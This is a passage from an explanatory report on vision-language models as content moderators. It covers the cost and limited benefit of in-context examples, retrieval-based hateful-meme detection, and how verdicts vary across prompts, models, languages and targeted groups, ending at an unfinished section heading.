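With typical examples, Gemma 4 handled about 10 posts a minute, roughly 6.5 times slower than with the full policy. The model had to process many more images and do so in three calls. The researchers also ran only 10 posts at a time instead of 50, because the examples took up so much of the chip's memory.

Using examples similar to each post was slower still, and raised Gemma's average time per post from 0.95 seconds with the policy to 14.7 seconds. The server can process examples once and reuse the result if they are the same for every post, but not if they change each time.

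The table shows what it cost to run the whole benchmark of about 4,000 posts on the two commercial models.

| Guidance | Gemini 3.5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Full policy | $41 | $63 |
| Random examples | $158 | $819 |
| Typical examples | $113 | $2,001 |
| Similar examples | $494 | $2,553 |

Using typical examples thus cost about 3 cents a post with Gemini, 2.7 times as much as using the policy, and about 50 cents a post with GPT-5.6, 32 times as much. At those rates, checking every post that Bluesky users wrote in 2025 would cost about $40 million with Gemini and $700 million with GPT-5.6. The examples did not meaningfully improve either model's F1.

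### Four examples of hateful memes

Giving models examples had already produced disappointing results on memes. *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open VLMs on six meme datasets, first with no examples and then with four. The table shows accuracy on three of the datasets. HarMeme consists of political memes about COVID-19, and MAMI tests whether a model can recognise misogyny.

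| Model | Hateful Memes, none → four | HarMeme, none → four | MAMI, none → four |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 57.6% → 57.2% | 48.6% → 59.6% | 58.3% → 62.7% |
| Qwen2-VL (2B) | 54.2% → 59.1% | 56.7% → 65.8% | 51.0% → 58.8% |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 63.2% → 63.8% | 64.1% → 67.2% | 58.5% → 66.1% |

The researchers concluded that examples don't help with memes. They found a consistent gain only on the HarMeme dataset, and even that gain is modest. About 65% of the HarMeme test memes are harmless, so a program that called every meme harmless would do about as well as the best of these models.

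Accuracy also rose on MAMI, but the models became slightly worse at telling hateful memes from harmless ones. This ability is measured by the AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen hateful meme a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gets 50%. With examples, the AUC fell from 67.2% to 64.8% for the smaller Qwen model and from 76.2% to 73.4% for the larger one. The examples had raised accuracy by moving the point at which the models labelled a meme hateful. A platform that has token scores can move that point by changing the threshold, without using any examples.

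The results were similar on Harm-P, a set of memes about US politics. The larger Qwen model's accuracy barely changed, from 55.5% to 55.6%, while its F1 rose from 0.23 to 0.65. A program that flagged every meme in the test set would get a higher F1, 0.68.

Performance didn't steadily improve when the researchers used more examples. All three models are old and small, and LLaVA-1.5's developers hadn't trained it to learn from examples in the prompt. We can infer little about Gemini 3.5 from these results, but they are consistent with what happened to the weaker models on Bluesky posts.

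### Letting similar memes vote

Mei and colleagues proposed RA-HMD, a method that keeps the examples in a searchable store instead of in the prompt. The system finds the stored memes most similar to a new one and classifies the new one by a vote of their labels.

This works only if "similar" means similar in hatefulness. The skunk meme from the Hateful Memes paper and its harmless copy with roses contain the same sentence, so an ordinary similarity search might treat them as close neighbours. RA-HMD therefore trains the VLM in two stages.

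In the first stage, the researchers fine-tune the VLM to answer "hateful" or "benign". At the same time, they train a small added network that converts the numbers the VLM computes just before it answers into a list of 1,024 numbers for each meme. A simple classifier learns to predict the label from that list.

In the second stage, they freeze the VLM and train only the added parts. For each training meme, the system finds a very similar meme with the same label and a very similar one with the opposite label. It then adjusts the lists to reduce this loss:

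loss = −log( eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) )

Here a is the similarity to the meme with the same label, and b is the similarity to the meme with the opposite label. If both are 0.8, the loss is 0.69. If training raises a to 0.9 and lowers b to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.40. Training therefore moves memes with the same label closer together and lookalikes with different labels further apart.

To judge a new meme, the system finds its 20 nearest neighbours and adds up their similarities, counting hateful neighbours as positive and harmless ones as negative. A standard function then converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

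score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the sum

If a meme has only three neighbours, two hateful ones with similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 and a harmless one with a similarity of 0.8, the sum is 0.9 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.8. This gives a score of 0.69, so the system would classify the meme as hateful.

The store makes the system easy to update. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed with an earlier system, in *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning*, that developers can add new examples without retraining. In the RA-HMD paper, scattering black and white pixels over the test images reduced the accuracy of voting from 81.8% to 76.6%, and adding distorted memes to the store raised it to 78.4%. Training on Hateful Memes took about four hours on one consumer graphics card and cost around a dollar.

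Voting helped most with kinds of memes the model hadn't trained on. The researchers fine-tuned the larger Qwen model on Hateful Memes and tested it on other datasets, taking examples from each new dataset's training data. The first two results columns show ordinary fine-tuning.

| Test set | No examples | Four examples in the prompt | RA-HMD with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarMeme | 55.2% | 62.4% | 81.7% |
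| MAMI | 61.9% | 66.0% | 75.6% |
| PrideMM (LGBTQ+ themes) | 64.5% | 55.4% | 69.3% |
| MultiOFF (offensive memes) | 63.1% | 62.0% | 63.8% |

The comparison favours voting because it could pick 20 neighbours from about 3,000 labelled memes in HarMeme and 9,000 in MAMI, while the prompt held only four examples. Voting hardly helped on MultiOFF, which has only 445 training memes, so it may need a large set of labelled memes to work well.

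But adding more examples to the prompt didn't reliably help, so the number of examples probably isn't the main reason for the gap. Voting also worked better than putting examples in the prompt for versions of the model without RA-HMD's training. The labelled memes evidently contained useful information that the models didn't pick up from the prompt.

Similar memes helped here, whereas similar posts did harm on Bluesky. Two differences may explain this. RA-HMD learns a measure of similarity that reflects the labels, while the search on Bluesky used a general-purpose one. The meme store also contains close neighbours of both kinds, so the labels of similar harmless memes can count as votes when a harmless meme is classified.

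### Copying answers

Three studies from 2025 offer possible reasons why VLMs make poor use of examples. They used image captions, medical scans and questions about images rather than moderation tasks, so their explanations have to be checked against the results on posts and memes.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking or Reasoning*, asked whether VLMs learn how to do a task from examples or merely copy the examples' surface features. They began with two older models, which answered questions about pictures in one or two words. The accuracy of one model, OpenFlamingo, rose steadily as the number of examples increased, provided they came from the same dataset as the question. When the examples came from a different dataset with the same type of task, the gain was small or absent.

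Examples from the same dataset helped partly by showing the model what form the answer should take. The scoring program accepted only exact matches, so it could mark a correct two-word answer wrong if the expected answer was one word. Showing the form would help little in moderation, where the prompt already lists the permitted labels.

The researchers then tested newer models with up to 72 billion parameters, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They gave the reasoning models examples with a worked explanation as well as the answer. On M³CoT, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, only six of fourteen models did better with examples than without, and the largest gain was 3.3 percentage points. The comparison favored using examples, because the researchers took each model's best result from four different numbers of examples.

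The quality of the explanations hardly mattered either. For the two models in the published comparison, removing examples with wrong answers or supplying correct explanations raised or lowered accuracy by less than 2.5 points. If the models had been learning the method from the examples, better explanations should have made more of a difference.

Huang and colleagues suspect that models often copy the answer of a similar example or give the most common answer among the examples. They illustrate copying with individual cases, but they don't measure how often it happens. Following the majority can't fully explain the models' decisions on Bluesky posts. Gemini and GPT-5.6 were given nine harmful examples for every safe one, so a model that only followed the majority would have flagged every post.

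Copying from the nearest example explains the results better. Copying works when similar items usually have the same answer, which is often true of simple questions about pictures. It is much less true of moderation. In ModerationBench, 65% of the near-moderated posts were safe, although each closely resembled a labelled one, so a model that copied the closest example's label would have been wrong about most of them. This would explain why similar examples caused so many false alarms, but nobody has counted how many of those false alarms came from copying.

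### Ignoring the pictures

A model might also rely on the text of the examples and make little use of their images. dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025), in *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, tested this with seven models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. Each model was given pictures with captions and then wrote a caption for a new picture. Most of the models did about as well when the example pictures were blacked out but their captions were kept, and some did better when the example pictures were removed altogether.

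They also measured attention, which is roughly how much weight a model gives to each part of the prompt as it writes. Several models gave most weight to the beginning and end of the prompt and little to the pictures in between. One InstructBLIP model instead focused on the images and ignored the captions. Attention is weaker evidence than the blackout test, because a large weight doesn't prove that the model used that part of the prompt well.

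If moderation models behave the same way, examples would be least useful where the violation is in the picture, such as nudity or gore. But a caption describes its picture, so a model can infer roughly what the picture showed from the caption alone, while a label such as "graphic media" provides far less information. Blacking out the example images in ModerationBench would be a simple way to test how much they contribute.

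Whether examples help also depends on how the model was trained. Models trained on sequences that mixed several images and texts usually improved with more examples. Those trained on single image-caption pairs got worse, and LLaVA-1.5's score dropped to zero with eight or more examples. The same model gained nothing from four examples on Hateful Memes.

Training a model to follow instructions can also weaken its use of examples. The instruction-trained version of the model Idefics2 wrote better captions than the version without this training when given no examples, but did worse when given many. This evidence comes from one small model, but if the effect holds for current models, it may be one reason why written rules improved results on Bluesky more dependably than examples did.

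### Following the mix of labels

The mix of labels in the prompt can influence the verdict whatever the examples contain. Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025), in *BiasICL*, showed this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models had to judge whether skin lesions were malignant and whether chest X-rays showed a collapsed lung. The researchers kept the number of examples constant and changed only the share with a positive diagnosis. As that share rose, the models gave more positive diagnoses for the same test images, in a nearly straight line. (Claude declined to answer too often on the X-rays for the researchers to include it there.)

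This could explain some of the excess flagging on Bluesky, where 90% of the examples in a full prompt were violations, compared with under 3% of real posts. It can't explain why similar examples did worse than typical ones, since both sets had the same proportion of violations. It also doesn't affect every model equally, since Gemini 3.5 was given that same proportion and still flagged only 3% of random posts.

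Xu and colleagues advise developers to match the mix of examples in the prompt to the mix of cases in actual use. This is hard for moderation because a prompt with 100 examples that matched Bluesky's random posts would contain 97 safe posts and three violations, too few to illustrate nine harmful labels. A platform could include more safe posts, especially ones that resemble violations, without fully matching the real mix, but Majumdar and colleagues didn't test other mixes.

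The models also picked up differences between patient groups from the examples. When the examples showed malignant lesions more often in one skin-tone group than the other, the models' predictions for the two groups diverged by up to 30 percentage points. On the X-rays, where the groups were men and women, the largest difference was about 10 points. The models were much better at recognising skin tone than sex from these images, which may be why skin tone had the stronger effect.

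Balancing the groups didn't always solve the problem. Even with equal malignancy rates in the examples, GPT-4o predicted malignancy about 10 percentage points more often for patients with dark skin, a gap that was minimal without examples. The test set had only 104 skin images, so the size of that gap is uncertain. Similarly, a social network's moderators may have flagged one group's posts too readily in the past, and a model given those decisions as examples may do the same.

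## How verdicts differ between models, prompts, cultures and groups

A platform's verdict on a post should depend only on the post and the policy. In practice it can also depend on which model the platform uses, how someone worded the prompt, what language the post is in and who it is about. Even equally accurate models can give different verdicts. Two models that each judge 90% of posts correctly can disagree on as many as 20% of them, if they make their mistakes on different posts. Switching from one to the other would then change the verdict on one post in five without changing the platform's accuracy.

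Researchers study four kinds of inconsistency, each by changing one thing and keeping the rest constant.

| Inconsistency between | What changes | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Nothing | Share of verdicts that change, or spread of the error rates |
| Wordings | The prompt, but not what it asks | Share of verdicts that change, or shift in the error rates |
| Models | The model | Agreement beyond chance |
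| Groups or cultures | Whom the post is about, or where it comes from | Gap in false alarms and misses |

### Repeating the same request

Majumdar and colleagues ran their Bluesky tests with randomness turned off, so their results can't show how much verdicts would vary between runs on a system with some randomness.

Hu (2026) repeated some tests in *Safety-Flag*, though only with text. Hu ran each of 25 combinations of model and test set with three random seeds. The standard deviation of the error rate was usually zero and never more than 1.2 percentage points. Such small variation is expected, because the models always chose their most probable answer. The result is reassuring about the software, but it is little evidence of how consistent a model would be if it sampled its answers.

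### Swapping the answer letters

Safety-Flag combines about 200 items from each of seven existing test sets, roughly half of them harmful. The items include questions to chatbots, lines of dialogue and statements about minorities. The model chooses between (A), which flags the item, and (B), which doesn't. Hu also tried two other versions of the prompt on four of the models and three of the test sets. One reworded the instructions, and the other swapped the letters, so that (B) meant "flag".

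Each cell in the table shows the share of harmless items the model flagged, followed by the share of harmful items it missed. The Ethics set describes actions that are morally right or wrong. WildGuard contains requests to chatbots, some with a disguised harmful purpose. XSTest mixes unsafe questions with harmless ones that sound dangerous.

| Model and test set | Original prompt | Letters exchanged | Instructions reworded |
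|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, Ethics | 26% / 6% | 4% / 46% | 30% / 6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, WildGuard | 25% / 12% | 6% / 30% | 30% / 7% |
| OLMo-2-7B, Ethics | 3% / 80% | 73% / 2% | 6% / 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 97% / 0% | 33% / 3% | 49% / 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WildGuard | 12% / 27% | 6% / 33% | 13% / 30% |

Gemma flagged too much on the Ethics set when (A) meant "flag". After the letters were swapped so that (B) meant "flag", it flagged too little, and the share of all items it flagged fell from about 60% to 29%. Gemma apparently tends to choose (A), whatever the letter stands for. OLMo seems to lean towards (B), since it flagged far more after the swap.

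Rewording the instructions can change a model's error rate enough for a platform to notice, even when it doesn't change whether the model makes more false alarms or more misses. Hu reports that this direction of error stayed the same in 11 of 12 cases. One of them was Llama on XSTest, where false alarms fell from 97% to 49% but were still more common than misses.

The token score described earlier could have the same weakness. If a model tends to be biased towards the word "Yes", every post gets a higher score than it should. A platform can correct for a steady bias by using labelled posts to choose its threshold, but it has to choose the threshold again whenever someone edits the prompt.

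### Rewording questions and altering pictures

The broadest evidence on how wording affects VLMs comes from *PARC* (Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues, 2025). *PARC* tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions about images from seven datasets, none of which concern moderation, and altered either the question or the image in 11 ways.

Six of the alterations should leave the answer unchanged: turning the question into an instruction, shortening it, lengthening it, and blurring, brightening or rotating the image. The other five should change the answer. For example, "Which animal has longer fur?" became "Which animal has shorter fur?", or the two animals swapped places in the picture. A model is consistent if its answer stays the same after the first kind of alteration and changes after the second, regardless of whether its answers are correct.

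Consistency alone would reward a model for being reliably wrong, so the researchers also scored each model's reliability:

reliability = (2 × accuracy − 1) × certainty

Certainty runs from 0, when the model treats every option as a likely answer, to 1, when it treats only one as likely. On two-option questions, a model with a certainty of 0.9 scores 0.54 if its accuracy is 80% and −0.54 if its accuracy is 20%, because the score penalizes confident wrong answers. For questions with more options, the formula is adjusted so that guessing still scores zero.

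The models were sensitive to changes in both questions and pictures. They had the most trouble when a change reversed the meaning, as with "not". Models from the same family behaved alike, and the InternVL2 family was the most reliable. Schmalfuss and colleagues therefore suspected that training data explains these differences.

Models' trouble with "not" could matter for moderation, because policies are full of prohibitions. In the ModerationBench prompt, the definition of S8 states that a post "shall not contain rude or impolite content", and the model has to choose S8 when a post does contain it. Majumdar and colleagues didn't try a version that simply describes rude posts, though it would be easy to test.

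### Adding detail to the policy

Gemma 4 kept the same verdict at every level of policy detail on 95% of random posts, and Qwen3.5 did so on 96%. These figures are less impressive than they sound because nearly all random posts are plainly safe, and a program that never flagged anything would be 100% stable.

The posts that a model flagged at least once are more informative. Gemma flagged 38 posts with the full policy, so it flagged at most 38 at every level of detail. Its verdict changed on about 50 others. Of the roughly 88 posts that Gemma flagged at least once, it therefore flagged at most 43% every time. The same calculation for Qwen3.5 gives at most 46%. The level of detail in the policy matters a great deal for posts at any risk of a flag.

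Some of these changes are improvements, since more detailed rules are supposed to alter verdicts. Between 1% and 2% of random posts lost their flag when the researchers added Bluesky's reasons to the label definitions, and did not regain it. About another 1% gained a flag when the researchers added the reasons but lost it when they also added the detailed rules. This second pattern is hard to explain except as instability, because both prompts contained the reasons.

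On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, the models also changed their choice of label as the policy grew. Most changes were between neighbouring labels, such as two kinds of sexual content. "Rude" and "sexual" were the least stable labels for both models.

### Opposite errors and misplaced confidence

Models also differ when they get the same prompt. Hu tested six general-purpose language models on all seven text-only sets. Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy.

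| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Calibration error | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.37 | 0.12 |

Llama flagged almost everything, including someone's account of how freeing it was to come out to their parents. OLMo let more than half of the harmful items through. One of them was a statement, containing no slur, that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

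All six models are small and old. Newer models can also make one kind of error more often than the other, though the imbalance is smaller. GPT-5.4 mini flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 19% of the harmful ones. Four models trained for safety screening made fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models did on average, but one of them, ShieldGemma, missed half of the harmful items. Its built-in policy covers only four kinds of harm.

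To calculate the calibration error, Hu sorted the verdicts into ten groups by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of verdicts that were right:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of verdicts in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

If a model's average confidence in a group of verdicts is 95% and 75% of them are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy for that group is 0.20. All six models were overconfident. Llama's calibration error was only 0.03 on harmful items, which it nearly always flagged, but 0.73 on harmless ones.

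A simple correction called temperature scaling removes much of the overconfidence. It divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant T, which Hu chose for each model using half of the labelled items:

corrected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)), where z = log( P(flag) / P(don't flag) )

For Gemma, the best temperature T was about 6.2, which lowers a score of 0.99 to 0.68. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error to between a third and a sixth of its original size, depending on the model.

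If a platform switches from Llama to Gemma, a threshold of 0.9 could mean something very different. Correcting the scores makes them easier to compare, but it doesn't change any verdicts, because a score above 0.5 stays above 0.5. It also keeps the posts in the same order of confidence, so it doesn't help the platform decide which ones to send to a human reviewer. If reviewers took the half of the items the model was least confident about, the error rate on the rest would fall from 14% to 4% for Qwen2.5-32B, but only from 32% to 25% for OLMo. OLMo had one of the lowest calibration errors in the table, so good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence will help a platform choose which posts to review.

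### Seven systems judge the same sentences

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems on hate speech, also using only text. They tested two dedicated moderation services, from OpenAI and Mistral, four general-purpose models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3) and Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity.

*AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, describes how the school's researchers built 1.3 million test sentences. Each sentence combines "all" or "some", the name of a group and a hateful phrase. Some sentences also encourage hostility or exclusion, and others encourage physical harm. The 125 groups are defined by characteristics such as race, religion, occupation, education or interests, and their names include both neutral terms and slurs. Because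 the same phrases are used with every group, a difference in scores between two groups can't come from the rest of the sentence.

Different systems often gave the same sentence very different scores. Mistral's moderation service was the most likely to call a sentence hateful, while GPT-4o and Perspective were more moderate. The systems agreed most on attacks concerning race, gender and sexual orientation, and much less on attacks concerning education, class or personal interests. PsyPost's *AI hate speech detectors show major inconsistencies, new study reveals* reports that one model gave a hateful statement about Christians a very high score while another scored it much lower, and that scores for a sentence about "woke people" also varied widely.

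Fasching and Lelkes conclude that the systems separate acceptable from harmful speech at different points, and that the gap between them depends on the group being discussed. If so, a platform can't make two systems equivalent by adjusting one threshold. For example, if a new system is as strict as the old one about race but more lenient about education, lowering its threshold until it catches the same insults to people without degrees would make it flag more sentences about race than the old system did.

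A small share of the sentences were neutral or positive, such as "all [slur] are great people." Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service treated the slur as harmful anyway, while the other systems seemed to give more weight to the friendly meaning. Some people use slurs for their own group in a friendly way, and a platform can reasonably allow or forbid this, but it should decide for itself instead of inheriting a supplier's choice.

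The study measures how much the systems disagree but can't show which is right, because the researchers had not yet compared the scores with human judgements. The scores may also run on different scales, so 0.6 from one system might mean the same as 0.8 from another. That would exaggerate the overall disagreement, though a fixed difference in scale wouldn't explain why the systems agree more about some groups than others. The study's sentences are also blunter and more uniform than most of what people write online.

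### Two models with the same policy

Majumdar and colleagues found much closer agreement between VLMs that had the same written policy. They measured it with Gwet's AC1, which, like Cohen's kappa, makes an allowance for chance:

AC1 = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa and AC1 estimate chance agreement differently. Kappa can be very low when almost every post has the same label, even if two models hardly ever disagree. AC1 largely avoids this problem.

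On posts that Bluesky had moderated, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 had an AC1 (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.78. With eleven possible labels, chance agreement under AC1 is at most about 9%, so the two models must have given different labels to between 20% and 22% of the posts.

Agreement was higher on the other sets, but on random posts high agreement is weak evidence that the models judge alike. With the full policy, Gemma flagged only 38 random posts and Qwen only 34, so they would have agreed on about 93% of the set even if they had flagged no posts in common.

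Qwen and Gemma's disagreements on moderated posts followed a pattern. Qwen often chose "pornography" where Gemma chose "sexual" or its equivalent for cartoons, and it often labelled posts as safe that Gemma labelled as rude. Gemma labelled a post with an obscene insult to Christ "intolerant", as an attack on Christians, while Qwen labelled it only "rude". Other pairs of models differed in similar ways. For example, Gemini 3.5 labelled many posts as rude that Gemma labelled as intolerant or threatening.

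By default, Bluesky puts a warning in front of sexually suggestive posts and hides pornographic ones, so when Gemma and Qwen disagree about which label applies, the choice of model would determine whether a post gets a warning or is hidden. For posts on the border between rude and safe, it would determine whether people see them at all.

When models disagree, it is often unclear which is right. Two people who wrote the annotation guide reviewed each disagreement between Gemma and Qwen and chose the better decision, with "both" and "neither" as options. Their agreement was poor (kappa = 0.27). They preferred Gemma's "sexual" to Qwen's "pornography" in 89% of cases, so Qwen was probably too strict there. But when the choice was between "rude" and "safe", they made the same choice only 40% of the time, so a platform can't expect its models to agree on such posts either.

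These models agreed with each other much more than the systems in Fasching and Lelkes's study did, probably because they are newer, the moderated posts include many obvious violations, and the models shared a policy. When Majumdar and colleagues added the detailed rules to the prompt, agreement rose between most pairs of models, whereas adding Bluesky's general reasons made little difference or slightly reduced it. Detailed rules make a model rely less on its developer's idea of what is harmful.

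### Memes from six languages

In *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested seven VLMs on memes originally made in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish. Earlier multilingual tests had mostly used translated English memes. The researchers wrote each prompt in English and in the meme's language, and tried it both without examples and with one example of each label, picked by native speakers.

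No model did equally well on every set of memes. With English prompts and no examples, the F1 score of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model on average, ranged from 0.61 on Bengali memes to 0.76 on Arabic ones. We can't attribute this variation to culture alone, because the sets also differ in how they define hate and in their proportion of hateful memes, which ranges from 13% in Arabic to 58% in German.

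Changing the language of the prompt gives a cleaner comparison because the memes stay the same. The table shows the results for the Arabic memes when the prompt contained no examples.

| Model | English prompt: false alarms / misses | Arabic prompt: false alarms / misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% / 50% | 2% / 54% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22% / 14% | 57% / 7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8% / 61% | 13% / 68% |
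| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 20% / 54% | 31% / 57% |

With an Arabic prompt, GPT-4o mini flagged more than half of the harmless memes, and its F1 fell from 0.66 to 0.32. Wang and colleagues think its safety training centres on English, and that in other languages it reacts to individual words, such as slang or aggressive terms, without recognising the joke. Giving it one example of each label cut false alarms to 10% but raised misses to 36%.

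The effect varied by language and model. Averaged over the six languages, GPT-4o mini's F1 fell from 0.62 with English prompts to 0.55 with native-language ones, while Gemini's hardly changed. Arabic accounts for more than four fifths of GPT-4o mini's drop, and in Italian the native prompt improved its score.

For English memes, the English prompt and the native prompt should be identical. Yet GPT-4o mini's published false-alarm rate is 45% with one and 29% with the other, while its F1 is the same. Either the model gave different verdicts on a second run, or one of the figures is wrong. In both cases, a gap of 16 percentage points between two prompts is not enough to show that the language made the difference, though the 35-point rise in Arabic is much larger.

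The German results are even less reliable. The false-alarm rates for the four models in the table are all multiples of one eighth, and almost all their miss rates are multiples of one eleventh. This suggests a test set of only about 19 German memes, so a single verdict would change the false-alarm rate by more than 12 percentage points.

Some platforms translate posts into English before checking them. To simulate this, Wang and colleagues ran the captions through Google Translate and found that every model did worse on the translations than on the originals. In one example, an Arabic meme about a couple's quarrel has a caption that translates literally as "You made me hate girls." Arabic speakers would read it as an exaggerated complaint, like saying that someone has put you off dating. In English, it looks like a statement of hatred towards women, and the model flagged it.

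Meaning lost in translation may not be the only reason for the worse results. The researchers translated the caption but left any words inside the picture in the original language, so the model had to handle two languages at once. Native speakers also gave the German-to-English translations full marks for preserving meaning, yet Wang and colleagues report a drop for translations in general. Translating the words in the picture too might reduce the loss of accuracy or introduce further mistakes.

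### Pictures of men and women

Image moderation systems have treated images of men and women differently in the past. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024), two of three conventional nudity classifiers wrongly flagged artworks showing women significantly more often than artworks showing men.

*Architecture Matters* (Zawadzka and Głomb, 2026) tested whether VLMs that give a decision and a written reason are fairer than older classifiers that judge an image by its similarity to known categories. The test images came from a large collection of captioned web pictures for which annotators had recorded the apparent gender of the people shown. The study measured how often each system wrongly rejected images of men and of women.

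Two models were stricter with images of men, while two others removed images of women more often. Models that reason about their decisions were not consistently fairer than the rest.

A gap in false alarms between men and women doesn't always mean that a model is biased, because the pictures may differ. If the women in a collection wear swimwear more often than the men, even a model that ignored gender would wrongly flag the women more often. But all the models judged the same pictures, so the pictures alone can't explain why some were stricter with men and others with women. A platform that replaced its model could therefore become stricter with the other gender without changing its policy.

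### One meme, ten target groups

The best way to isolate the effect of the targeted group on a verdict is to change only the group. *FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) does this with 500 memes, each made in ten versions aimed at Muslims, Jews, Black people, white people, women, men, transgender people, gay people, immigrants and disabled people. The 5,000 memes cover 25 techniques, such as sarcasm, disguised slurs and visual metaphors. Some are harmless, including counterspeech, which repeats hateful language to oppose it. About two thirds of the memes are hateful.

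The table compares macro-F1 on these memes with macro-F1 on Hateful Memes and on MAMI, the misogyny dataset mentioned earlier. None of the models received examples or extra training.

| Model | Hateful Memes | MAMI | FBHM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Pixtral (12B) | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| InternVL3.5 (8B) | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
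| GPT-5 mini | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Two thirds of the memes were hateful, so tossing a coin would give a macro-F1 of about 0.49, and flagging every meme would give 0.40. GPT-5 mini barely did better than the coin, and the open models did worse. Larger models might do better, but the researchers didn't test any.

The models made similar mistakes. They missed disguised hate, such as a meme that replaces "white" and "black" with their computer colour codes, or one that condemns prejudice against a group and then adds that it's "opposite day". They wrongly flagged counterspeech and harmless memes that named a group in an odd mix of capital and lower-case letters. In most of these cases, the models seem to have relied on a meme's words and paid too little attention to how they were used.

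Bhaskar and colleagues raised Qwen3-VL's score on the new memes from 0.46 to 0.73 without changing its weights. They learned a small list of numbers for each layer of the model and added it to the model's internal state as it processed a meme:

new state = old state + c × α × v

Here v is the learned list for that layer, α sets the strength for that layer, and c sets the strength for the whole model. The researchers learned v and α from 500 of the new memes, which were made from 50 of the original designs. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 500 memes had almost no effect.

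The gain may not carry over to other memes. The same researchers designed both the training and test memes, and the model's score on Hateful Memes rose by only one or two points. The model may mostly have learned how this team makes and labels memes.

Qwen3-VL's macro-F1 was somewhat uneven across the ten groups when the prompt contained 32 examples, falling between about 0.4 and 0.5 for most of them. With the learned adjustment, it was between 0.7 and 0.8 for all ten. This is good evidence that the improvement wasn't limited to a few groups, but it doesn't rule out unequal treatment, because macro-F1 combines wrongly flagged memes and missed hateful ones into a single score. A model could wrongly flag harmless memes about Muslims and miss hateful ones about men, and still get the same score for both groups.

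## Applying exceptions and recognising missing context

The ten versions of each FBHM meme differed only in whom they attacked, which shouldn't affect the verdict. Researchers can also change something that should affect it, such as the reason for sharing a picture, and check whether the verdict changes. Many models do badly on this test even though they label most posts correctly.

### One photograph, three purposes

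Suppose someone posts a photograph of a leg with a deep open wound. It might illustrate a news report about a bus crash, help a nursing teacher explain how to clean such a wound, or carry the caption "Bet you can't look at this for ten seconds".

Platforms may treat the same footage differently depending on its context. YouTube's reviewers first check whether content breaks a rule and then look for context that justifies an exception. Under its *Violent or graphic content policies*, YouTube may remove footage of people injured in a road accident, but may limit the same footage to adults if news coverage explains the situation. In its advice on exceptions, YouTube says it is more likely to allow footage of open wounds in surgery if the video explains the operation, and less likely if the title promises to "gross out" the viewer.

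A model that reacts only to the wound would flag all three posts, but it could still score well on a test set. If 80 of the set's 100 injury photographs were meant to shock and 20 were news or teaching, the model would reach an accuracy of 80% and an F1 of 0.89 by flagging all of them, without applying any exception.

*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) found this kind of failure in a text-only test. Models judged the same text under different criteria, including one for harmful intent and one for usable instructions. Someone who asks how to get away with murder shows harmful intent but gives no instructions, yet Llama 3.1 flagged the question under both criteria. On conversations between people and chatbots, GPT-5.2 matched 91% of the dataset's ordinary labels. But when the correct verdicts under the two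 criteria differed, it got both right only 17% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 7%. Tossing a coin for each verdict would get both right 25% of the time, so the models must often have given the same verdict twice.

Agreement with human moderators can mislead in a similar way. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) used a language model to audit more than 193,000 moderation decisions that another model had made at Reddit, where they work. The audit checked whether the written rules supported each decision. In about 6% of cases, the decision matched the human label but the audit found no rule to support it. The audit also rated about 80% of the model's apparent misses as defensible under the rules. The human moderators may have relied on unwritten norms, or the audit may have been too lenient. People checked its ratings on only 30 cases, and agreed with them moderately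 well.

The reason for a moderation decision can affect how similar posts are treated later. The Oversight Board's *Graphic Content in Awareness-Raising Context* (2026) describes a dermatology teacher's video of skin peeling from a hand, which Meta removed and later restored. The teacher had appealed because the video was educational, but Meta restored it because it showed only surface-level flesh and the burns weren't severe enough to justify removal. The decision therefore doesn't settle whether a lesson showing a deeper burn would stay up.

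### How RuleSafe-VL takes a policy apart

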